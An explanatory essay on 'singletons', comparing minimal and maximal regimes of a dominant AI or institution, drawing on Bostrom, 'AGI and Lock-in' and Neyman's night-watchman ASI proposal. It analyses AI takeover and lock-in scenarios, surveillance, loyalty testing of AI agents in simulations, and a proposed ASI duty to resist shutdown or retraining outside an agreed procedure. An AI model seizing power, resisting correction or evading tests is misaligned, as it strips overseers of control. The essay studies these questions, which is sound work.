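# Minimal and Maximal Singletons: How Much a Dominant AI Would Have to Control

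## What a singleton is and how widely it can rule

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in the late 1990s; in set theory it means a set with only one member. The idea often comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because a very capable AI system, or a small group of people controlling one, might gain enough of a lead over everyone else to make those decisions alone.

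How much such an agency would control is a separate question. It could limit itself to stopping anyone from building a rival or wiping out humanity, and leave people to their own governments and habits. Or it could also run the economy and decide what people may read and how they live at home. Writers disagree about which of these regimes would last and whether one that began with a narrow role would keep to it.

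### Bostrom's definition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005; published in a philosophy journal in 2006) lists two powers that the agency at the top would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't specify what the agency wants, who belongs to it or how it came to power.

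A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach, because it might not be able to control them. But several singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

Bostrom's earlier wording was looser. In a mailing-list message of September 1998, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power with no external competition, constrained only by physical nature and "self-imposed standards". Such a power could keep up a "tooth-and-claw" ecology inside its own borders if it wanted to. Two months later Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition, but he was clear that a singleton need not be a single mind and could contain many independent minds, including human ones. By 2005 he had added the ability to deal with internal challengers and to control things like taxes.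 The older wording shows more clearly that any limits on a singleton's behaviour, beyond physical ones, are self-imposed, since no outside party is strong enough to enforce them.

In the 2005 note, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would also be one if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a "transcending upload" (a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent) if it came to dominate the world. Bostrom also allows for singletons without a ruler in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced people and cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count the values and their holders together as one agency.

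A self-enforcing moral code could also create a singleton. Such a code might require its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it, and can check well enough who else does, holdouts gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate action across all of world society, the result is a singleton with no government. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom adds a stable alliance of leading powers to the list of possible singletons.

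These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and Bostrom gives this as the reason for having one word for them. A world government in the usual sense is only one type.

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might rule in such a way that the people living under it would hardly notice it from day to day. It would enforce certain background conditions, such as those that guarantee security, or carry out a few other minimal tasks of government. He warns against picturing such a machine as a large human bureaucracy, which is rigid and tends to micromanage and expand its own powers. Some singletons would have those faults and others might not. This is a weak claim, since it is only about what is possible. Bostrom does not describe a mechanism that would keep the machine in the background, or a test that would show people beforehand which kind they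 were building.

### How one agency could get to the top

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has the definitions that most later writers use. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, and could then form a singleton.

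A decisive strategic advantage is relative to the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy. At the peak of the Cold War, 70,000 nuclear warheads stood ready for use, according to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), yet neither side could rule the world with them. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the leader must have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. A regime that could win any war but could not stop one hidden laboratory would not meet that definition.

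A lead of this kind is one way a singleton could form. Bostrom also describes a slower way, in which support for a single authority grows as coordination problems become more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. He calls the question open but thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has already grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection would help a singleton to form, while widespread cryptography might hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control.

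How a singleton forms probably affects how widely it would rule. One that grew out of a treaty would start with whatever limits its founders could agree on, while one that grew out of a technological lead would start with only the limits its makers had built into it.

### Power held and power used

By Bostrom's definition, even a singleton that does almost nothing is immensely powerful. An agency that can defeat any threat to its supremacy, from a foreign army to a domestic revolt, can presumably also collect taxes from unwilling people, and Bostrom lists that ability separately in any case. A minimal singleton blocks only rival superintelligence and existential threats (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), while a maximal singleton directs all human affairs, including the economy, information and private life. Both could have the same capacity despite using it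 so differently.

Bostrom treats the unused capacity as an advantage. A singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that barely disrupts the lives of its inhabitants, and it need not prohibit novelty or experiment, because it could still step in later if some development turned malignant. But the people living under it have reason to worry about this unused power, since it would work equally well for purposes nobody had agreed to.

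This is a problem for anyone who hopes for a singleton that is weak by design. An international agency that had authority only over advanced computer chips, and that the great powers could disband whenever they chose, might be a very good idea, but it would not be a singleton. If an agency does qualify, its restraint has to come from within, through the goals of the AI system, a constitution that its officials obey, or a division of control among members who check each other. The self-enforcing moral code may be an exception, because its power consists of what its followers already do to one another, so it seems to have little unused power.

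### Watching and commanding

A regime that issues very few orders may still need to monitor a great deal. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a clear example in its thought experiment about "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks us to suppose that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

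The world would then need to ban only the construction of the device. To enforce that ban, the authorities might have to shut down physics departments, confiscate glass and batteries, pay networks of informants, raid homes and constantly monitor digital communication. Even this optimistically assumes that law and order survive. Although the ban is narrow, the policing would reach into every house, because any house could hold the materials.

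In the same paper Bostrom names two capacities that the present world lacks. One is preventive policing, meaning surveillance and interception good enough to make it virtually impossible for any individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, particularly acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. The other is global governance, a reliable way of solving coordination problems between states even when vital security interests are in play. These roughly match the difference between watching and commanding, though policing includes stopping people as well as seeing them. Because the two capacities are separate, a world could have a great deal of one and little of the other.

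A singleton can also control more so that it needs to monitor less. To guard against biological weapons, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that laboratories would not own the machines. The regime would interfere more with one industry but could monitor everyone who works in biology less closely. Bostrom (1998) had proposed a far more extreme version in a mailing-list message two decades earlier. If people lived as uploads, a singleton could arrange their world so that it would be physically impossible for them to hurt one another, steal, or forcibly keep others from entering communities of their choice. Such a regime would not have to look for thieves, but it would have to control the hardware on which everyone lived.

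In theory, a regime could also do the reverse, watching everyone constantly but giving few commands. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) consider a regime that assigns each person a loyal AI agent to observe them constantly. They think this goes much further than stability would require. But they note that a regime able to prevent revolutions could still let people change the system by voting. Under a regime that did both, citizens would have no privacy but might have considerable say in how they were governed.

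### The ruler lasting and its form lasting

Much of the interest in singletons comes from the possibility that one might never end, which is usually called lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. Lock-in can also be gradual, since a group could make its society a little more stable each decade and settle its values over centuries.

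They contrast this with the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), on which lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. The difference matters for a minimal singleton that could widen its mandate tomorrow but almost certainly never will. Its narrow mandate is locked in if lock-in depends on how likely change is, but not if it depends on whether anyone is able to make the change, because the singleton itself is able to. A singleton's promise of restraint can therefore at most make it unlikely that the singleton will widen its mandate.

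Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution can be stable against some sources of change and not others. For example, certain people's decisions might be the only thing that could change its values. Their main argument is about a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic dominance, aims to keep power, and has any number of stably aligned agents (AI agents that keep pursuing the goals the institution gave them, whatever they learn). They argue that it would be technologically feasible for such an institution to survive for at least millions of years, but they mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to build one.

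If the argument works, it shows that the ruler would last, but not that it would keep its original form. An institution that aims to keep power will do what that takes, so a regime that began with a short list of prohibitions may lengthen the list if a new danger calls for wider rules. The same agency would still be in power, but its rule would no longer be narrow.

In a single section of his 2004 paper, Bostrom says that a singleton could be minimalist, but that to be sure of its stability it would also have to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. He expects this to involve separate tax codes for different kinds of agent and perhaps an outright ban on creating the most dangerous kinds. A regime like that might be unobtrusive, but its responsibilities would be substantial.

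A singleton's form of government can also outlast its rulers. A democratic world republic, for example, could keep the same limits on its officials' powers even as each election replaced the officials. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

A good form of government, once lost, would be harder to restore in a singleton than in an ordinary state. When one country adopts a ruinous system, Bostrom notes, competitors may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people may leave, and the example of better-run societies may inspire reform. A singleton would have none of these correctives unless it deliberately kept different societies going within itself.

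### Five degrees of rule

"Minimal singleton" and "maximal singleton" are descriptive labels for the two ends of a range, and most of the literature uses other names. Finnveden and colleagues write about dominant institutions, and writers on AI risk often refer to totalitarian regimes. Eric Neyman uses the term "night-watchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for his proposal to limit a superintelligence to keeping world peace. Regimes between the two ends take on some of the tasks of government. Each regime in the table keeps the tasks of the one above it and adds more.

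| The regime | What it forbids | What it must see | What it must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks rivals and extinction threats | Rival superintelligence; weapons that could end civilisation; breakaway settlements in space that could grow into rivals | Large computing sites, high-risk laboratories, space launches; homes as well, if such weapons become easy to make | A force that can stop violators; AI systems strong enough to understand what others are building |
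| Keeps the peace | War and conquest; in stricter versions, violence and theft between individuals | Armies, arms factories and borders; in stricter versions, individual conduct | A guard over borders and some means of settling disputes |
| Manages shared resources | Unlicensed claims on commons such as outer space | Ownership, output and income | Taxes, subsidies, and registers of property and territory |
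| Controls technology and ideas | Research, inventions and teachings that might unsettle the regime | Laboratories of every kind, publications, private communication | Licences for research; censorship |
| Directs everything | Whatever it has not approved | Every person, all the time | The economy, the news, schools, administration and the terms of private life |

Even the top row requires a decision about how bad a threat must be before the regime acts. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world acquires much stronger policing or governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. A regime that acted on this threshold, which is well below extinction,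 would have many more things to forbid than one that cared only about the survival of the species.

"Keeping the peace" can also have a narrow or broad meaning. A regime that only prevented wars between states could ignore burglary. The singleton in Bostrom's 1998 message would make theft and violence between individuals impossible, so it would govern far more of daily life.

A regime starts to look like an ordinary government when it manages shared resources. In the 2004 paper Bostrom worries that competition might favour minds that have given up consciousness or enjoyment for efficiency. He considers a ban on such minds crude and costly, and prefers to tax the efficient arrangements and subsidise the kinds of life that people value. To levy that tax, the regime would have to know who owns what and which sort of mind is doing the work. He also points to resources in space that nobody yet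 owns and that the fastest colonisers would otherwise take.

An institution might control technology and ideas out of caution as easily as out of ambition. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI agents might drift from their original goals when they meet certain arguments or unfamiliar situations. An institution that feared this enough could refuse to investigate some philosophical questions and, if it had the power, stop everyone else from investigating them. It could even halt technological progress so that it never had to apply its old values to anything new. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime with truly loyal agents probably wouldn't need to police ideas, since the rest of the population could not threaten it whatever they believed.

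A narrow regime could also end up controlling ideas in another way. Bostrom uses "technology" in the broadest sense, and counts scientific ideas, ideologies and concepts among the things that might be destructive to the civilisation that discovers them. In the easy-nukes case, the dangerous object is a piece of knowledge. A regime that wanted only to block extinction threats would then have to skip the intermediate rows of the table and go straight to controlling research and publication, without involving itself in taxes or borders. The order of the rows is therefore only a rough guide to how a real regime would grow.

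AI would change total rule mainly by reducing the number of people needed to maintain it. Past dictatorships needed large numbers of people to watch, report and enforce, and those people could stall or change sides. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI would let an ever smaller group collect and act on enough information to control a population completely, without enlisting millions of willing functionaries. If AI agents could also produce the regime's energy and goods, as Finnveden and colleagues assume, its subjects could not bring it down by refusing to work. Such a regime might produce what Bostrom calls a "fossilized world", a completely static society with no individual experiment or enhancement and no social reorganisation. He thinks this would be undesirable in itself, even as a defence against worse outcomes.

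The range measures how much of human life a regime governs, not how good the regime is. A maximal singleton might in principle be kind, and a minimal one would leave a cruel national government in place as long as that government built no forbidden weapons. Some singletons do not fit on the range. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry points out that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate it on coming to power. Such a singleton would have used more power than any government in history, but it would have no people to govern.

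## The view that controlling three things is enough

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a dominant institution could last for millions of years and might need to control only about three things to do so. This is the most developed case that a regime could stay in power while doing very little.

The argument assumes the three features of a dominant institution: uncontested dominance, any number of stably aligned agents and a drive to keep power. The agents are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so the argument doesn't need superintelligence. An aligned agent is good at pursuing the institution's goal and harms the institution only by accident. The dominance may be temporary at first, but Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could make it permanent, unless it met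 a powerful alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources.

They call this part of their case solid. They are less sure that AI agents can keep their goals indefinitely, though they think it more likely than not. But their confidence is that the institution could survive if it used as much control as it liked, up to a personal watcher for every human being. They call their estimate of how little control would be enough "more speculative", because it is easier to establish that control is possible than to guess the minimum.

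### Two versions of the list

*AGI and Lock-in* lists the necessary controls in its summary and again in a later section on how much control an institution needs.

| Area | What the institution must control, in the summary | What it must control, in the later section |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Building weapons of mass destruction | Access to military capabilities, offensive or defensive |
| Rivals | Building an institution of similar economic or military strength | No separate entry |
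| Departure | Leaving to colonise uninhabited parts of space | Escaping the institution's reach |
| Ideas | No entry | Possibly, spreading some ideas |

The later list treats rivals as a military problem and adds ideas as a possible third item, though Finnveden and colleagues say it's fairly likely that ideas wouldn't be a problem. The institution would then only have to prevent extremely destructive capabilities and unauthorised travel to regions of space that it doesn't yet govern.

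In the summary, a competitor of similar economic strength is a danger even if it has no weapons. The later list omits this case because it includes rivals only under military capabilities. The summary's wording seems safer, since an institution that let a peaceful competitor grow to its own size would have lost the economic dominance that the argument starts from.

Neither list includes rival superintelligence, although blocking it is the defining task of a minimal singleton. It would presumably count as a competing institution under the summary's wording. The later section mentions better AI only as an exception to the claim that ideas don't matter.

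### Weapons and rival powers

An enemy of the institution could try to grow strong enough to resist it, or could try to destroy it.

If the institution's lead were large, a group would need a long time to grow strong enough to resist it. A group that began with a thousandth of the institution's strength would have to double its relative strength ten times to catch up, and its factories, power plants and forces would be hard to hide. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think that a defensive build-up would be very difficult, and that the institution could probably detect one without significant surveillance.

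The faster a rival can grow, the less warning the lead provides. A rival growing at 3 per cent a year would need more than two centuries to make up ten doublings on an institution that did not grow. Advanced AI might make growth far faster. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) speculate in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first project to develop superintelligence could quickly automate over 99 per cent of the economy and build its own army. A hidden rival with similar technology might also grow quickly, so the institution would have to look for it earlier and more carefully.

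The institution would be difficult to destroy because it could keep copies of its information and AI systems, along with resources for rebuilding, in many places across the Earth. It could then replace any store that an earthquake or a bomb wiped out, so only worldwide destruction would end it. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that preventing worldwide destruction might require extensive surveillance, but points out that any civilisation that wanted to avoid imminent destruction would face the same requirement. This is a fair reply to the charge that lock-in is unusually demanding, but people under the regime would still have to live with the surveillance.

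The argument is also about the institution's safety, which is different from the safety of the people it rules. Finnveden and colleagues say that a biological pandemic would not threaten the institution, mainly because AI doesn't run on biological hardware and an AI civilisation wouldn't need humans. The summary's ban on weapons of mass destruction would cover an engineered virus, but an institution that cared only about its own survival would have no reason to enforce that part of the ban. A minimal singleton that protected humanity would have to control everything that could kill its people as well as everything that could overthrow it.

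Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt about the military item is cybersecurity. Some hacks might cause worldwide problems in a very centralised world but not in a more decentralised one. Keeping many copies in different places protects against local disasters but is a poor defence against hacking, because copies that run the same software share its flaws, and one attack could reach them all. The institution could use several different systems instead, but it would then have to make sure that each was loyal.

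Elsewhere, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes dealing with hostile computer viruses by preventing anyone from constructing them. But a person can write a virus at home on an ordinary computer, and stopping everyone who might do so would require much closer monitoring than looking for a hidden army. If this objection is right, the claim that the military item needs little surveillance is doubtful.

### People who leave

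An institution that controlled the whole Earth could still lose its dominance to people who left. Finnveden and colleagues explain that anyone outside its reach could build their own civilisation until it posed a threat. The essay *how to make the future better* suggests that unclaimed resources in the solar system could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A country or company that took them could outgrow and dominate the others without military action.

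Leaving might not take much energy either. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. A group heading for a single star would need only a very small fraction of that energy. Preparations to leave could therefore be much smaller than preparations for war, so the institution would probably have to monitor launches directly.

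A large lead in rockets might already give one country some of this control. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also discuss whether the United States could then lock rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back.

Finnveden and colleagues think that emigrants would probably stop being a danger once the institution had sent out its own colonists and controlled all accessible resources in space. It could then let people travel freely, but only because it would already govern everywhere they could go.

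Emigrants would also matter less if it were much easier to defend a star system than to attack one. *AGI and Lock-in* makes this point about alien civilisations, which couldn't threaten the institution if occupied territory were safe from attack. The same reasoning seems to apply to a breakaway colony. Neither the institution nor the colony could conquer the other, so the institution would keep the territory it already held but would no longer be a singleton. The ban on departure would then protect its supremacy and its claim to new territory, but the institution could survive without the ban.

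### Why human opinion would matter less

Authoritarian governments usually try to limit which ideas can spread. The argument that a dominant institution wouldn't have to do this is probably the part of the case that matters most for anyone who would live under one.

Past rulers had to care what people thought because they depended on them. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes two ways people inside a state have brought it down. Sometimes essential supporters, such as the military or the security forces, launched a coup or stood by when they could have stopped one. In other cases the rebels won even though the state's supporters consistently opposed them. If AI agents did the work of soldiers, police and officials, there would be no human supporters to change sides. A large enough advantage in strength would let the state defeat any remaining rebels.

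Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian societies were obviously richer and happier. They also suggest that monarchies may be more stable when people hold religious beliefs that justify the monarch's rule, because otherwise people's egalitarian instincts may lead them to object. AI agents would not need such a justification, because they could share the institution's goal. The population could then believe and say whatever it liked about the regime, because the AI agents whose loyalty mattered would not be persuaded.

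Forethought describes a more disturbing way to make surveillance unnecessary. After AGI, a dictator might be able to choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of human children. A population designed to endorse the regime would never rebel. Such a regime might monitor people less than the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, but it would interfere with them far more deeply.

Some human opinions would still matter a great deal. MacAskill and Hadshar think the most obvious arrangement for the first AGI project is to give its governing board ultimate authority over the AI systems. The agents would then do what the board wanted, and the board's members could disagree or change their minds. Opinion would stop mattering altogether only if the agents served something fixed. Forethought gives the example of an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. The regime would store copies of the AGI's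 neural weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in several places, and would reload the original to check that the working systems still followed the constitution.

The rest of the population could still have influence by voting, since Finnveden and colleagues think AI agents could preserve goals such as keeping future decisions democratic. Elections would have force because the agents treated the results as binding. If the agents stopped doing so, voters could not strike or revolt effectively.

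A footnote in *AGI and Lock-in* describes how this could go wrong even with loyal agents. Suppose the institution values keeping power, obeying the wishes of some human population, and not interfering much with that population's beliefs. If a new technology led people to want to replace the institution, it would have to give up one of these values. The population couldn't overthrow the institution, but its opinions could still matter, depending on which value the institution's makers ranked lowest.

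Finnveden and colleagues allow that a regime might have to control ideas in two cases. The first, which they think unlikely, is that AI agents might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments. The second is that some technology, such as better AI, might be a particular threat to the regime.

### Staying ahead of other AI systems

A watcher has to understand what someone is doing to monitor them effectively. An AI agent of roughly human ability could watch a human at least as well as another human could. But if it watched an unaligned AI system that was much more capable at some tasks, it might not understand the purpose or consequences of the system's actions. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by prohibiting all superior systems.

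It could also stay ahead by improving its own agents, but then it would be harder to check that they were loyal. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes testing the agents in simulated situations, including crises in which disloyalty would do the most damage. This works best when the testers are at least as capable as the agent, because they can then notice any clue that would reveal the test to it and recognise harmful actions. An institution that never improved its AI would keep this advantage. One that wanted stronger agents could make each new version only slightly more capable than the last and have several testers check every decision, but Finnveden and colleagues only hope that this would work.

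The easiest way to keep the agents trustworthy, then, is to stop improving them, but an institution that did so would also have to stop everyone else from improving theirs. Finnveden and colleagues mention that the institution might rely on a less effective kind of AI because its goals were more stable, and might then need enough surveillance to keep technology from advancing past that level.

Such a ban could be much broader than a ban on superintelligence, because it would cover any AI system better than the institution's own. If those were about as capable as humans, the ban would start just above human ability. People could criticise the regime freely but could not build an AI system that might do better medical research than its agents. This is probably the largest restriction that the case for light control leaves in place, and it is hard to guess from the phrase "military capabilities".

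### What happens without each assumption

If other powers could contest the institution's dominance, they would already have the forces it needed to deny them. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that if the first project to build AGI set off a large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly became more capable, the project might soon be dominant enough to disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. They think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but say we don't know how fast, sustained and concentrated it would be. Their note is also closer to work in progress than to a finished argument.

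They think a private company is the least likely to get this far, since its government could take control. Other countries could pressure a government project by threatening war or withholding essential chipmaking components, and might get access to the AI system that way. A group of governments that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a more consensual route, in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

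A short period of dominance might be enough. Forethought imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. Some arrangements could last indefinitely even without a dominant power. A country could use AGI to enforce its constitution at home, and two countries could have their military and police AI systems enforce a treaty if each could verify the other's systems. But these countries would still have to deal with their neighbours, so controlling three things would not be enough for them.

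If the agents were not stably aligned, the regime would again depend on supporters who might turn against it. It would have to watch its own agents, and might have to suppress ideas that could change their loyalties. Finnveden and colleagues allow for some imperfection, since less reliable agents could do some essential tasks under limited supervision, or the regime could use many redundant services unlikely to fail at once. The number of agents also matters, because a regime with only a few could not replace workers who went on strike. If alignment failed completely, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world, so ordinary human politics would not return.

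Loyalty might also require great sacrifices. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the commenter Wei Dai questioned whether feasibility was the right thing to ask about. He wrote that if the only feasible method of lock-in lost 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, that would be the more important fact. Riedel had already said, in reply to an earlier comment, that he and his co-authors were mostly arguing about feasibility. This is a reasonable limit on the paper's main claim, but the claim that little control is needed is partly about what must be sacrificed. If the agents stayed loyal only because the regime had halted philosophy or technological progress, the regime might last for millions of years, but it would be controlling far more than three things.

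Without a drive to keep power, an institution might ignore a growing rival or hand over control when asked. Some people, however, want an institution that can give up control. MacAskill and Hadshar want the first AGI project to have explicitly temporary governance, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years. The project would have to hold off rivals until the deadline and then accept whatever the members decided, even dissolution. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for this, since it describes institutions that pursue their values until something outside stops them or their values imply that they should stop.

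An institution that wanted to keep power for as long as possible might want to control more than the minimum. If controlling a fourth thing would make it slightly safer and had little downside, it would have a reason to do so. Finnveden and colleagues give good reasons to think that it could survive without the extra control, but they don't argue that it would choose to go without it.

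## The proposal for a superintelligence that only keeps the peace

A dominant institution might survive while controlling very little, but it would need a reason not to control more. Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, wants to build that reason into the system. His night-watchman ASI, named after an idea in political philosophy, would only keep the peace.

### Nozick's night-watchman state

A night-watchman state protects its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts and does little else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick tried to show that such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, and without anyone intending to create it.

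Nozick starts from John Locke's "state of nature", where there is no government but people still have a duty not to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. Anyone who suffers such a harm may punish the offender and demand compensation. But people who judge their own cases exaggerate the damage and punish too harshly, so feuds drag on, and some victims are too weak to punish anyone. People therefore form associations whose members defend one another. Being always on call is a nuisance, though, and a paranoid member can drag everyone else into his quarrels. So firms start to sell protection and use fixed procedures to decide who is in the right.

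Sooner or later, clients of two protection firms will quarrel and the firms will disagree about who is right. Nozick considers three outcomes. One firm might win every battle, and the loser's clients would switch to it. Each might win near its own headquarters, so that clients moved or changed firms until each firm had a territory. Or the two might be so evenly matched that they agreed to obey a common court to avoid constant fighting. In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system. Competition doesn't keep several firms in business, because the value of a firm's protection depends on how strong its rivals are, and customers won't settle for the second strongest.

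The dominant firm is not yet a minimal state, because some people will have refused to join it and will want to enforce their own rights. It can forbid them from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. If it monopolised force in this way (except for immediate self-defence) but protected only paying customers, it would be what Nozick calls an "ultraminimal state". He then argues that anyone who forbids a risky act for their own safety must compensate those the ban disadvantages. The firm can do this by protecting the people who refused to join, which makes it a minimal state. Nozick admits that this last step relies on the operators' conscience, since they might choose not to compensate anyone.

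He also works out what two people would do without any moral constraints. Suppose that if only one joins the dominant firm, that person gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both join, each gets 5, and if neither joins, each gets x, where x is less than 10. Whatever the other person does, each does better by joining. If x is more than 5, they both end up worse off than if neither had joined. Countries that could each build a superintelligence might be in a similar position. Each would rather have one than let a rival have the only one, even if they would all prefer that no country had one.

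### The situation Neyman has in mind

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) applies the idea of the night-watchman state to relations between countries. Neyman wrote the post after a week's visit to Forethought, but the proposal is his own and Forethought hasn't endorsed it. He later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under almost the same name.

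Neyman expects the time around the first superintelligence to be dangerous even if researchers have completely solved alignment. If many people have powerful AI, small groups could carry out bioterrorism. If only one or two countries have it, countries that are behind might do something drastic, such as starting a nuclear war, to stop an enemy from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He therefore thinks the world's first priority should be to prevent major catastrophes without giving up much of the value of the long-term future, as would happen if a bad system of government were permanently locked in.

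The basic version of the proposal suits a fairly specific situation. Several powers, such as the United States and China, are racing to build superintelligence, and war is possible though perhaps not likely. People expect to go from making most important decisions with little AI help to having a superintelligence within a year or two. They have also more or less worked out how to train AI systems that they can trust. A leading country or coalition then builds the watchman, perhaps as the main part of a treaty that ends the race.

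Neyman claims there is some version of this that no powerful country would want to stop, that would protect humanity in the short run, and that would lock in almost nothing. A safe period with few permanent decisions is supposed to let people think carefully about what future they want. Whether one version could have all three properties depends on exactly what the watchman would have to do.

### What the watchman would have to do

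Neyman gives the watchman seven duties but says little about what it would need to observe to carry out each one. Most entries in the table under "What it must see" are therefore based on what the duties seem to imply.

| Duty | What it must see | What it must be able to stop | Does it go beyond blocking rivals and catastrophes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Troop movements, weapons, signs of genocide, people preparing to release a virus | An invading army, a government carrying out genocide, a bioterrorist | Partly, since many invasions would threaten neither humanity nor the watchman |
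| Watch with as little intrusion as possible | Enough to carry out the other duties | Attempts to hide an attack | No |
| Prevent competing superintelligences | Large training runs and the AI systems that come out of them | A training run, or the use of a system that would oppose it | No |
| Preserve its own integrity | Plans to shut it down, hack it or retrain it | All of these, unless they follow the agreed procedure | No |
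| Prevent premature claims to space | Deals over territory in space, and launches | Probes on their way to settle it | Yes, unless the settlers could become rivals |
| Prevent other kinds of lock-in | How governments use AI on their own citizens | A regime that AI is about to make permanent | Yes |
| Prevent underhanded bargaining | Negotiations, including private threats | Extortion | Yes |

Keeping the peace means preventing large-scale aggression and disasters. National governments would still deal with individual murders and other small-scale crimes. Neyman imagines Russia preparing to invade Poland. The watchman would tell Russia that the invasion was bound to fail, and if Russia went ahead anyway, would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. He thinks the warning should normally be enough. But the warning would be credible only if the watchman could defeat any army on Earth, and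 the countries that build it might first have to give it forces of its own.

Neyman thinks an invasion would be easy to spot and guesses that bioterrorism would be "ultimately not that hard" to detect. He gives no argument for this guess, but the claim that the surveillance would be minimally intrusive depends on it.

The watchman could block training runs that might create other superintelligences, or audit those systems to make sure they would not do anything it would want to prevent. Countries will probably want powerful AI of their own, so Neyman also gives the watchman a duty to keep improving itself. As it became more capable, it could safely allow others to build more capable systems too. It might earn the resources to improve itself by taking part ethically in the world economy. But each improvement could change its goals, the problem that led Finnveden and colleagues to consider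 a regime that never upgrades its AI.

Nozick would probably object to this duty. In a later chapter he argues that a dominant protection firm may not stop people from joining or strengthening a competitor, even if the competitor might one day overtake it. He compares this with war, where a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack, but not at one that is merely arming and might attack later. Nozick thinks the difference is that the arming neighbour can do harm only if its leaders make another wrong decision, not that an attack is less likely. If a neighbour had a device set to go off within a week, the country could destroy it even if the device had only a small chance of conquering the country, but it could not bomb an arming neighbour that was just as likely to attack some day.

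A superintelligence that its makers cannot control is rather like the device, because once running it could do harm without any further human decision. One that a peaceful country builds for its own defence and keeps firmly under control is more like the neighbour's army. Nozick's principle therefore seems to allow the watchman to block the uncontrollable system but not the well-controlled one. Nozick considers the reply that the stronger party may be too weak to enforce anything by the time it is entitled to act, and thinks it may still have to hold back. But his examples involve ordinary firms and armies, and his conclusion is much harder to accept if waiting could lead to permanent rule by somebody else's AI. A treaty would also give the ban the consent of the countries that signed it, but not of any that refused.

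The watchman would protect itself from everyone, including its makers, unless they used a procedure that they had agreed on when they built it.

The duty about space is meant to protect people who don't yet know what they own. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England had signed a treaty giving the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks we wouldn't consider ourselves bound by it, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up. So if a country such as Singapore bought a large part of the universe today and sent out probes to settle it, the watchman should stop them. Neyman has no worked-out plan for opening space to claims later.

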